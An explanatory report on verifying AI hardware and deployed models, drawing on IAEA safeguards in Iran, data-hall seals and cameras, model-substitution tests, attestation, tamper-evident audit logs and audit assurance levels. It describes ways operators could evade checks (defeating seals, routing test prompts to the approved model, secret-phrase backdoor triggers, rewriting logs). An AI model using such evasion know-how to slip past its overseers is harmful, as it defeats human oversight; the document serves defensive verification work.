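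Seals and cameras let a small staff cover many places. The IAEA has more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards and a core group of about 275 inspectors, who verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

### What happened when the record broke in Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA had cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal but let the cameras keep running, with the recordings under seal in Iran. The agency could service the cameras every three months but could not see what they had recorded. It hoped to reconstruct what had happened during that period if Iran returned to the deal.

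That plan was disrupted within months, when a reported attack damaged a workshop at Karaj in June 2021. Inspectors did not examine the cameras until September, and one camera's storage unit was missing from the debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. The IAEA installed replacements in December but acknowledged in *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) that it could not be certain the workshop had produced nothing before then.

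The agency wrote that report in June 2022, as its inspectors were removing the cameras at Iran's request. It thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. Five months later the cameras were still in storage. The agency warned that a new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be more uncertain the longer the gap lasted (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2022). By September 2025 it had concluded that it would never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

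The record of enriched uranium lasted longer because inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants. They were at the Fordow plant on 10 June 2025. Three days later Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined the attacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

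The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 440.9 kg. A year later, the agency reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored some of the most highly enriched material. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let it in.

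Little had changed by November 2026. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The agency never established a baseline for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

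Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, blames the attacks for the disruption to inspections and argues that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The attacks are a fair explanation of why inspections stopped in June 2025, but they don't explain the loss of the centrifuge record, which mostly followed from Iran's own decisions in 2021 and 2022.

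The uranium record would probably be easier to repair than the centrifuge record. If inspectors regained access, they could measure the uranium again and compare it with the June 2025 estimate, though they might struggle to tell whether any missing material had been destroyed or hidden. Nobody outside Iran has a reliable count of the centrifuges it has made since 2021.

AI hardware is like the uranium in this respect, because the manufacturer's sales records provide an independent total. If site A's seals and cameras failed for three months, inspectors could spend another 250 hours testing all 500 servers against those records and set a new baseline, but they still wouldn't know where the servers had been then.

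### Sealing a data hall

Most of the equipment needed to apply this method to a data centre already exists, but the arrangements for giving inspectors control of it are still proposals.

| Measure | At nuclear sites | At AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Seals that inspectors attach and check | Routine | Proposal; seals are available, but racks may need different doors and panels |
| Cameras that inspectors control | Routine | Proposal; the cameras already on site usually belong to the operator |
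| Tamper-proof enclosures | Cameras have sealed housings that reveal tampering | Server enclosures still need design work |
| Instruments that monitor activity | Some plants have had enrichment and flow monitors | Network taps and power sensors for verification need more research |
| Inspectors with ongoing access | IAEA rules allow for it at plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Treaty draft only |

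Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for AI agreements. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

Seals and cameras are not among the six layers, but the sensor layer needs physical protection. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved engineering problem, and they expect the technical layers to remain vulnerable to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are. Seals and cameras would help here, because a manager who wants to remove forty servers from a sealed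 hall probably needs technicians, guards and drivers to keep quiet.

The treaty draft from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100s (two eight-accelerator servers), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Under the draft, there would be fewer inspections once chips have tamper-resistant mechanisms that can report how they are used.

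At site A, a simpler scheme for export inspections might work like this:

1. Inspectors test every server, record its serial numbers, and seal the rack's doors and removable panels.
2. They install cameras at every exit and above the aisles, with each camera in view of another and on a separate power supply.
3. Staff bring all equipment in and out through one loading door, where they open each crate and scan the serial numbers on camera.
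4. Before a technician opens a sealed rack, the operator sends the inspectors a notice giving the reason and the serial numbers of the parts going in and out.
5. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random days and compare the notices with the seals, the images and the racks.

The last two steps come from nuclear fuel factories. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes "mailbox declarations", in which the operator submits its operating data almost as events happen, and inspectors visit on randomly chosen days. The operator has to commit to its account before it knows whether anyone will check, so it can't adjust the account when inspectors appear.

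Cameras are less effective in a data hall than in a nuclear store. According to the IAEA guide, they work best in storage areas where few activities could look like the removal of material. In a data hall, technicians may push trolleys around all day, and a trolley carrying a failed server looks the same as one carrying a stolen server. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on seals inside the hall and on cameras at the doors.

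Repairs are the main practical difficulty. At the failure rate used earlier, technicians replace about 18 accelerators a year at site A, or one every three weeks, and each replacement breaks a seal. The operator could instead leave failed accelerators in place until an inspector's monthly visit, an average wait of about 15 days. Even if each failure disabled all eight accelerators in its server, the site would lose 18 × 8 × 15 = 2,160 accelerator-days a year, or about 0.15 per cent of its capacity.

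Fans, power supplies, drives and network cards fail too, and some of those repairs can't wait a month. For these, a technician could open the rack on camera and close it with a numbered temporary seal, and the inspector could test the rack's four servers on the next visit. This is weaker than having an inspector present, but it leaves only one rack in doubt.

### How reliable are seals?

In the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico assessed 94 kinds of seal, some commercial and some developed by the US government. The team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods, and found that price was a poor guide to security. The team thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve them.

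These were specialists trying to defeat seals, and the result is about three decades old, so it doesn't give the failure rate of a modern seal in a data centre. It is still strong evidence that inspectors shouldn't treat an intact seal as proof that nothing was opened. The IAEA has an independent body assess all its authorised sealing systems for vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to prefer them to a seal from a catalogue. Such an assessment can improve a seal's design, but the chance of noticing an opened rack also depends on how carefully inspectors examine the seal.

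Many seals of the same kind may not provide much more protection than one. Suppose each seal has an 80 per cent chance of revealing an opening, and forty missing servers were taken from ten racks with one seal each. If the seals were independent, the chance that all ten would fail is about one in ten million. But someone who has learned to defeat one seal can probably defeat the other nine, so the chance of detecting the removal could be close to 80 per cent.

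Adding a different kind of device helps much more. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a plausible diversion route with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as a seal and a camera. If each has an 80 per cent chance of revealing a removal of material and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent. The failures of two cameras on the operator's network would be related, because one administrator might be able to disable both.

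Seals also break by accident. If trolleys and careless technicians damage 2 per cent of site A's seals between visits, inspectors will find two or three broken ones each time. They can test just the servers in the affected racks instead of repeating the whole baseline. For three racks, that means testing 12 servers, which takes six hours. The camera images may also show what happened. A broken seal is much more suspicious if the cameras above that rack stopped working on the same night.

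### Inspectors who stay

An inspector who stays on site can watch repairs, attach new seals and ask about anything that looks odd. Nuclear inspectors spend less time on site than the term "continuous inspection" suggests. The IAEA glossary defines it as maintaining continuity of knowledge by witnessing key operations and recording data, which may or may not require an inspector to be present all the time. The agency's equipment guide calls round-the-clock human surveillance "prohibitively expensive".

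Resident inspectors might be affordable for AI hardware, because a small space holds equipment worth a lot of money. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. The invented operator's four sites would need about 21 employees, who would cost roughly $3.2 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. That is less than 1 per cent of the $375 million that 1,250 servers would cost at $300,000 each. But one person can't watch 125 racks and a loading door at the same time, so the inspector would still need the seals and cameras. Having an inspector on site only during working hours, and scheduling all planned repairs for those hours, would probably provide most of the benefit for about a quarter of the price.

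AI companies have recently begun to accept resident assessors from outside organisations. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with embedded assessors from METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Anthropic's arrangement seems to give broader access, but to a few people from a single organisation.

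These assessors examine models and the companies' conduct, not hardware inventories. Someone with an employee's access to documents and colleagues might hear about missing servers, but would have no baseline to compare against and no seals to inspect. Hardware inspectors would also need different publishing terms. Redacting a report that mainly lists serial numbers and broken seals would do little harm, as long as the regulator received the full version. Delaying the report could do much more harm, because stolen servers can leave the country within a day.

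### What operators would object to

Operators have good reasons not to want outside cameras in their data centres. The images could show customers' equipment, the network layout and security guards' routines. A network tap is more intrusive, since it might expose a model or a customer's data. The treaty draft acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, using techniques that keep data confidential, and thoroughly vetting taps and sensors before they are installed.

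The simplest way to protect confidential information during an export inspection is to collect less of it. Inspectors who only need to know whether servers have left can point cameras at doors and rack seals, away from screens, and do without a network tap. The cameras can also encrypt and sign their images, as the IAEA's do, so that a thief can't easily read them and the operator can't replace them unnoticed.

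Some operators might offer to keep the recordings on site under seal and release them only if a dispute arises. Iran had roughly this arrangement between February 2021 and June 2022, and the agency could not see the recordings or, at Karaj, recover some of the data. A better compromise would be for each camera to send inspectors a signed daily message that confirms it is working and includes a digest of that day's images. The images would stay in the building, but inspectors would learn of a failure within a day and could later detect any alteration.

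A state may also object that inspection makes its sites less safe. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that carrying out normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". A government that fears an attack could say the same about a list of its largest data centres. Encryption doesn't resolve this objection, because the inspectors themselves have to know where the hardware is.

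The IAEA estimated that verifying Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal and a related agreement cost €10.4 million a year, roughly the price of 40 AI servers. Seals and a few visits a year would cost far less and would be a sensible condition for exporting several hundred servers to a buyer with a short track record. Cameras are worth adding where the servers could be driven to a prohibited country before the next visit. A resident inspector is harder to justify for an export licence unless the operator has already failed a check. Neither the inspector nor the seals would reveal servers at a site the operator never declared.

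## Does approved hardware show which AI model is running?

Approved hardware limits which models an operator can run, but it doesn't show which one is running. Suppose every seal at the invented operator's site A is intact and all 4,000 accelerators are genuine. A server with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory and can run any model that fits. A model with 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 64 GB. If the server's drives deliver 5 GB per second, it can load that model in about 13 seconds and replace it with a different one just as fast. An inspector who comes back in June will find the same seals and serial numbers whichever model is running.

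The operator can also change how a system behaves without changing the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including hidden system prompts (instructions placed before every conversation), the documents the system looks up, and adjustments to the probabilities it uses to choose each word. Operators also set filters, which block some requests or replies, and permissions, which determine whether the model may do things like send emails or run programs. Many of these settings are a few lines of text that an administrator can edit in minutes.

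Such changes have already affected the public, and counting servers would not have revealed them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the replies to 16 per cent of requests for one Claude model at their peak, and nobody detected the bugs for weeks.

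### A weapon with a software switch

Suppose an armed drone has a camera, a processor and a radio, and its software picks a target and then waits for a person to approve the attack. Someone could make the drone attack without waiting by changing one setting, without changing any of its parts. In the usual terms, given in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), this turns a "human-in-the-loop" weapon, which can select targets and use force only on a human command, into a "human-out-the-loop" weapon, which needs no human input.

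Inspecting the parts can still rule out some behaviors. For example, a drone with no radio can't request approval after launch. A radio shows only that the drone could request approval, not that its software waits for the answer.

Some proposals for arms control depend on this setting. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that states ban autonomous weapons from operating independently of humans and be more open about the capabilities of those they deploy. To verify such a ban, inspectors would have to read the software and then make sure nobody replaced it. States are unlikely to show rivals the targeting code of weapons they still use. The United States requires rigorous verification of the hardware and software in its own autonomous weapons, but a foreign government would have to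 take the results on trust.

### The evaluated model and the served model

Customers of AI companies usually can't inspect the software either. They send requests through an API, an interface between programs, and see only the responses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) investigates whether outsiders can link the model in a company's published safety evaluation to the model that answers their requests.

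The researchers examined nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about versions, change notices, safety evaluations and related matters. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples.

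All nine companies put version or date identifiers in their model names, and seven published quantitative safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the company had evaluated. An API reply may include a precise model name, but the company supplies that name itself.

Customers can request dated versions of GPT-5, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's safety document gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without stating which dated version produced them. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a deployed model, because it named a fixed version that customers could request, but they still couldn't check that its servers were running that version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases.

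The study measures what companies disclose rather than how they behave, so a company that never changed a model without notice would still score zero on verification if outsiders had no way to check. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies had terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which may discourage people from testing the models themselves.

They propose three triggers that would oblige a company to act after a change:

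- **Capability:** the system's benchmark results or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous capability. The company must evaluate it again in full.
- **Drift:** its replies to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold. The company must update its documentation.
- **Component:** the company changes a part of the system such as the prompt, a filter, the tools it can use or the routing of requests. The company must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

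The thresholds are illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might tune their systems to the test prompts. A component trigger avoids that problem because it requires no measurement. However, only the company knows when it has edited a prompt, so this trigger relies on the company to report honestly, whereas outsiders could check for drift themselves.

### Testing for a changed model from its replies

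A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently, so one unexpected reply is only weak evidence that the model has changed. To detect a change, a tester sends the same prompts many times, records how often each reply appears, and repeats the test later to compare the results.

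Some APIs also return log probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and compares the average log probabilities of the first token in two sets of replies. On 290 altered versions of five open models, the test achieved an AUC of 0.915, meaning a 91.5% chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. The test could detect a single step of extra training, and running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

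The same researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of what had changed. Some providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes didn't reply, and others wouldn't share details. The method also works only if the API returns log probabilities, as 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did.

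A newer test from Chauvin and colleagues uses only the text of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its reply to a given prompt with the same token, unless two tokens are almost tied. The testers look for prompts that produce such ties, because even a tiny change to the weights can break a tie. This test reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.61 for the next best text-only method at the same cost. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One of them also appears in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

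Both methods look for changes since an earlier date. A customer may instead want to know whether the provider is running the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that 250 requests clearly separated honest service from replacement of every reply in all 240 pairings of 16 models. A provider that replaces only some replies is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the replies that remain unusual after allowing for honest differences in settings. The table gives its detection rates for 200-request audits with Qwen3.8-27B as the advertised model and replies of ordinary length.

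| Model secretly used | 5% of replies replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

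The test raised false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of audits at any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. On short replies, two older tests detected none of the 10 per cent replacements once Mei and colleagues had allowed for the same honest variation. Their own test requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude from outside.

None of these tests can rule out a change that affects only rare requests. If someone trains a model to behave differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably see normal replies. A provider might also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the approved model. A change in permissions may not affect the text at all. For example, the drone's software might describe a target in the same words whether or not it then waits for approval.

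Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, as Camargo proves with a simple construction. Suppose a model gives the word "approve" a probability of 60 per cent and "refer" 40 per cent. The operator can multiply these by 4/3 and 1/2 just before the system chooses, making them 80 and 20 per cent. A differently trained model could produce the same probabilities with no adjustment. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell the two systems apart, however many replies they collect.

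### Recording a hash at the audit

An auditor with access to the operator's files can record exactly which model they examined by noting its cryptographic hash, the same kind of digest that a chip calculates for its firmware. The technique is mature, and hashing the 64 GB model at 1 GB per second takes about a minute.

The hash should cover the system prompt, filters, permissions, sampling settings and software versions as well as the weights. Otherwise, editing the prompt, as happened in the Grok incidents, would not change the hash. The auditor can publish the hash without revealing the weights. A short prompt is easier to guess than the weights, so the operator should add a secret random number to the prompt before hashing.

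Replicate, one of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall also examined, already identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that the served version is identical. This seems to overstate what the hash can confirm, because Replicate itself reports it, and a customer has to trust that Replicate's servers run the files it identifies.

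### Having the server report the hash

A protected environment inside the processors can show which model is running. The chip measures the software that starts in this environment. That software loads the model and settings, calculates their hash and has the chip sign it, much as an accelerator signs a report of its firmware. A customer compares the signed hash with the one from the audit. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the operator could show verifiers a server running the audited model and answer customers from another server.

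The protected environment reduces throughput only slightly if engineers configure it well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured Nvidia B200, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. Attestation caused no further slowdown in the *EnclaveX* (2026) tests.

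The hardware is therefore ready, but companies have been slow to use it this way. Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism at any of the nine providers for verifying the weights, prompt and filters in use. Like other attestation, the method depends on the chip maker and on the chip's key staying secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the method doesn't extend to some other companies' AI chips.

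### Checking a sample of replies

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and check whether the approved model gives the same reply. The provider must first disclose the random seed, the number that determines the system's random choices. Rounding differs slightly between machines, so even replies from the approved model don't always match. *DiFR* (2025) allows for this noise and detects a model compressed to 4-bit numbers with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, without adding overhead for the provider. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) predicts outputs exactly across several generations of Nvidia hardware, which makes the comparison pass or fail. For this, the provider must also report details such as its software versions and how many requests each machine processed together.

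Recomputing a reply takes the auditor about as much computing as producing it did, so checking 1 per cent of replies adds roughly 1 per cent to the total computing. If an operator secretly answers 1 per cent of requests with another model, the auditor needs 299 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those replies. The operator must commit to its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

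Companies may not want to hand over their weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise in which clients re-run selected parts of a proprietary model inside a protected environment and compare the results with hashes the provider recorded earlier.

Cryptographic proofs let someone check a reply without re-running the model. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the audit hash, and attaches a proof that the model with those weights produced the reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports such proofs for a model with 32 billion weights. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers, depending on the model and the length of the text.

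Solberg's system also proves only a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3 per cent of the time on one standard text. Each proof leaks a little information, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model. According to Solberg, though, it doesn't check the random choice of words, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a complete one.

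Proofs that need less computation also check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Full proofs of the same model with an earlier system took 388 seconds. Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the computation and works with a provider's ordinary software, but by default it allows just under half of the computation or of the generated tokens to break the rules. Song reasons that a provider trying to save money would usually cheat on a larger scale. This reasoning is sensible for catching a cheap substitute, but an operator who wants to alter a few important words could stay well within the limit.

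Attestation is the only one of these methods with low enough overhead to cover every reply from a busy service. Re-computing a random sample of replies would supplement it well, because this can expose a server whose key someone has stolen.

### Logs that can reconstruct a past configuration

Auditors also need to know which model and settings were live on earlier dates. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators have to establish which model and settings the chatbot was using when it advised the customer. At many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, test records and emails.

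| What the log should record | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| Model version and a hash of its weights | Which model was live |
| Prompts, filters and sampling settings | How the operator had configured it |
| Document sources and tool permissions | What it could look up or do |
| The time of each change and the users affected | Whether this customer received that version |
| Who approved each change, why, and any exceptions | Whether the change was authorised |
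| Hashes of requests and replies | Whether a disputed reply is the one the system sent |

Every change needs an entry, including emergency fixes and reversals. If an administrator loosens a filter at 14:00 and restores it at 15:00, a log that saves the settings once a day will show no change.

Ojewale and colleagues protect the log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, which reveals the edit. But an operator that controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the chain is consistent again.

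The operator can't rewrite the log unnoticed if it has already sent the latest hash to somebody else. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an outside timestamping service or a ledger run by a neutral party. The log can stay private, as with the daily digests of camera images. If the operator sends a hash every evening, it can rewrite at most the current day's entries without being noticed.

An outside timestamp doesn't prove that a log entry is true, and an administrator can still leave out a change. The protected environment could reduce this risk by signing an entry itself whenever it loads a model or changes a setting. If customers keep the replies they receive and the log has no matching hash for one, the operator has to explain what produced it.

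Who controls access to a log matters as much as who controls its entries. An operator might keep an accurate log but delete it after 30 days or refuse to show it to people investigating a complaint. Ojewale and colleagues ask who should have access and how long operators should keep the data, and recommend logging the auditors' access as well.

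## What should an audit report claim, and what should rules require after it?

Most people who rely on an audit read only a summary, not the inspectors' notes, and the summary can easily claim more than the inspectors found. Suppose the inspectors finish a faultless visit to the invented operator's site A and write, "The operator's systems contain only approved hardware." Nothing they saw contradicts that sentence, but they can't know whether it is true.

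### Rewriting an overbroad finding

The same visit would support this version:

> On 3 March we counted 500 servers at site A, one of the four sites on the operator's list. After arriving, we chose 20 of them at random, opened them and disconnected them from the network. All 160 accelerators inside were of an approved model and returned valid signed replies, and their serial numbers appear in the manufacturer's records of sales to this operator. If 70 or more of the 500 servers had contained an unapproved accelerator, we would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one of those servers. The operator supplied the list of sites and the floor plan of site A, and we did not check either. We did not examine any other parts of the servers.

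| Original words | What replaces them | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The operator's systems" | 20 of the 500 servers at site A | The inspectors saw none of the 750 servers declared at the other three sites |
| "contain" | The date of the visit | The present tense suggests that the finding still holds whenever someone reads it |
| "only" | The size of violation that the sample would probably have caught | The 480 unopened servers could hold some unapproved accelerators |
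| "approved hardware" | Accelerators with valid replies and matching serial numbers | Nobody checked the network cards, drives or boards |

The new version also explains how the inspectors chose the 20 servers, because the 95 per cent figure is correct only for a random draw. If the operator had chosen them, the chance of finding a violation that it wanted to hide would be close to zero. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if the operator says that one of the 20 is away for repair and offers another in its place. In that case, the inspectors should report 19 servers tested and one unavailable, then find out where the missing one is.

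The figure of 70 comes from using the sampling formula in reverse. The inspectors checked 20 of the 500 servers, so they work out how many would have to be bad for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The approximate formula gives 74 and an exact calculation gives 69. The sample could easily miss smaller violations. It had about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one bad server if there were 40, but only a 34 per cent chance if there were ten.

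These figures count servers because the inspectors sampled servers, not individual accelerators. An operator that put eight unapproved accelerators in each of 70 servers, 560 in total, would run the same risk of detection as one that put a single unapproved accelerator in each. Reporting the result as "70 accelerators" would therefore greatly overstate the check's sensitivity.

The "95 per cent" is only the probability that this sample would have caught a violation of the stated size. Readers may also mistake it for the probability that the operator is honest.

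The last two sentences of the finding are the ones an operator is most likely to want removed, since they draw attention to what nobody verified. But they are useful if new information arrives later. If a former employee reveals in June that site A has a locked room that wasn't on the floor plan, a reader can see from them that the March finding never covered it.

Few buyers will read a paragraph this long for every supplier, so the inspectors also need a short version. For example, "No unapproved accelerators found on 3 March in 20 servers chosen at random from the 500 at site A" is brief but still accurate.

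### Four levels of assurance

Readers can learn what an audit covered from a carefully worded report, but to compare audits they also need to know how much each auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | When it might be ready |
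|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system through an API; the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal documents, partial access to the systems' internals, interviews across the company | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, detailed records of computing use | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware supply chain | Possibly early 2027 |
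| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two depend on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

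The levels differ most in how they treat deception. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are representative. Those assumptions may be reasonable when a customer wants to know whether a developer follows its own safety policy, but they are poor ones for an export inspection, where the main concern is that somebody is hiding a diversion. In this framework, an auditor can rule out well-resourced cheating only at AAL-4, where most of the hardware checks also appear.

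The visit to site A doesn't fit neatly into any level. The inspectors used signed replies, a technique that Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-4, but they spent one day at one site, left three others unvisited, and took the operator's list of sites on trust. Calling this "AAL-4 testing" would be misleading, because a level describes everything an audit covers and assumes.

The framework's sample conclusion for AAL-1 is a good model for modest wording. In it, the auditor gives the length of the evaluation (three weeks) and the kind of access (an API), then reports finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The AAL-4 example, which no auditor could honestly write today, confirms that a company complied with restrictions "even accounting for potential evasion attempts".

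### When a finding should expire

An accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, respond to events such as a new release, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

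Aviation rules already require an organisation to apply for an amendment to its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. For AI, nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

The threshold is easier to set for hardware, because an inspector can count what changed. At site A, technicians replace about 18 accelerators a year, and it would be wasteful to cancel the whole finding each time. A workable set of rules might be:

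| What happens | What the operator must do | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces an accelerator with one of the same model | Log both serial numbers the same day | It stands, with one unit marked as untested |
| Servers enter or leave the site | Notify the inspectors beforehand | It no longer covers those servers |
| The operator installs a different model of accelerator | Get approval first | It lapses for the affected servers |
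| A seal breaks without explanation | Report it and leave the rack closed | It lapses for that rack until someone tests it |
| A year passes | Arrange a new inspection | It lapses completely |

The first three rules rely on the operator to report its own changes, and an operator that is diverting servers will not report it. The time limit is an important backstop because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. A high-risk site would still need surprise visits or daily challenges to its chips before the limit runs out.

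Someone also has to act when a finding lapses. Avellar and Grunewald stress that verification can only detect violations, so regulators must then investigate and, where they confirm a violation, enforce the rules. If an expired finding has no effect on the operator's next chip order, the operator has little reason to renew it. The US military's approved drone list has this weakness, since a changed part can take a drone outside its clearance without anyone noticing.

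### What existing rules require after approval

BIS requires Data Center Validated End Users to keep inventory logs and submit reports every six months. These requirements come closest to continuous accounting for chips, and Avellar and Grunewald described both as current in September 2026.

Servers could still leave and return between two reports, and the operator writes the log that should show these movements. The same records would be more useful to BIS if operators had to send each entry when they made it, as nuclear fuel factories do with mailbox declarations.

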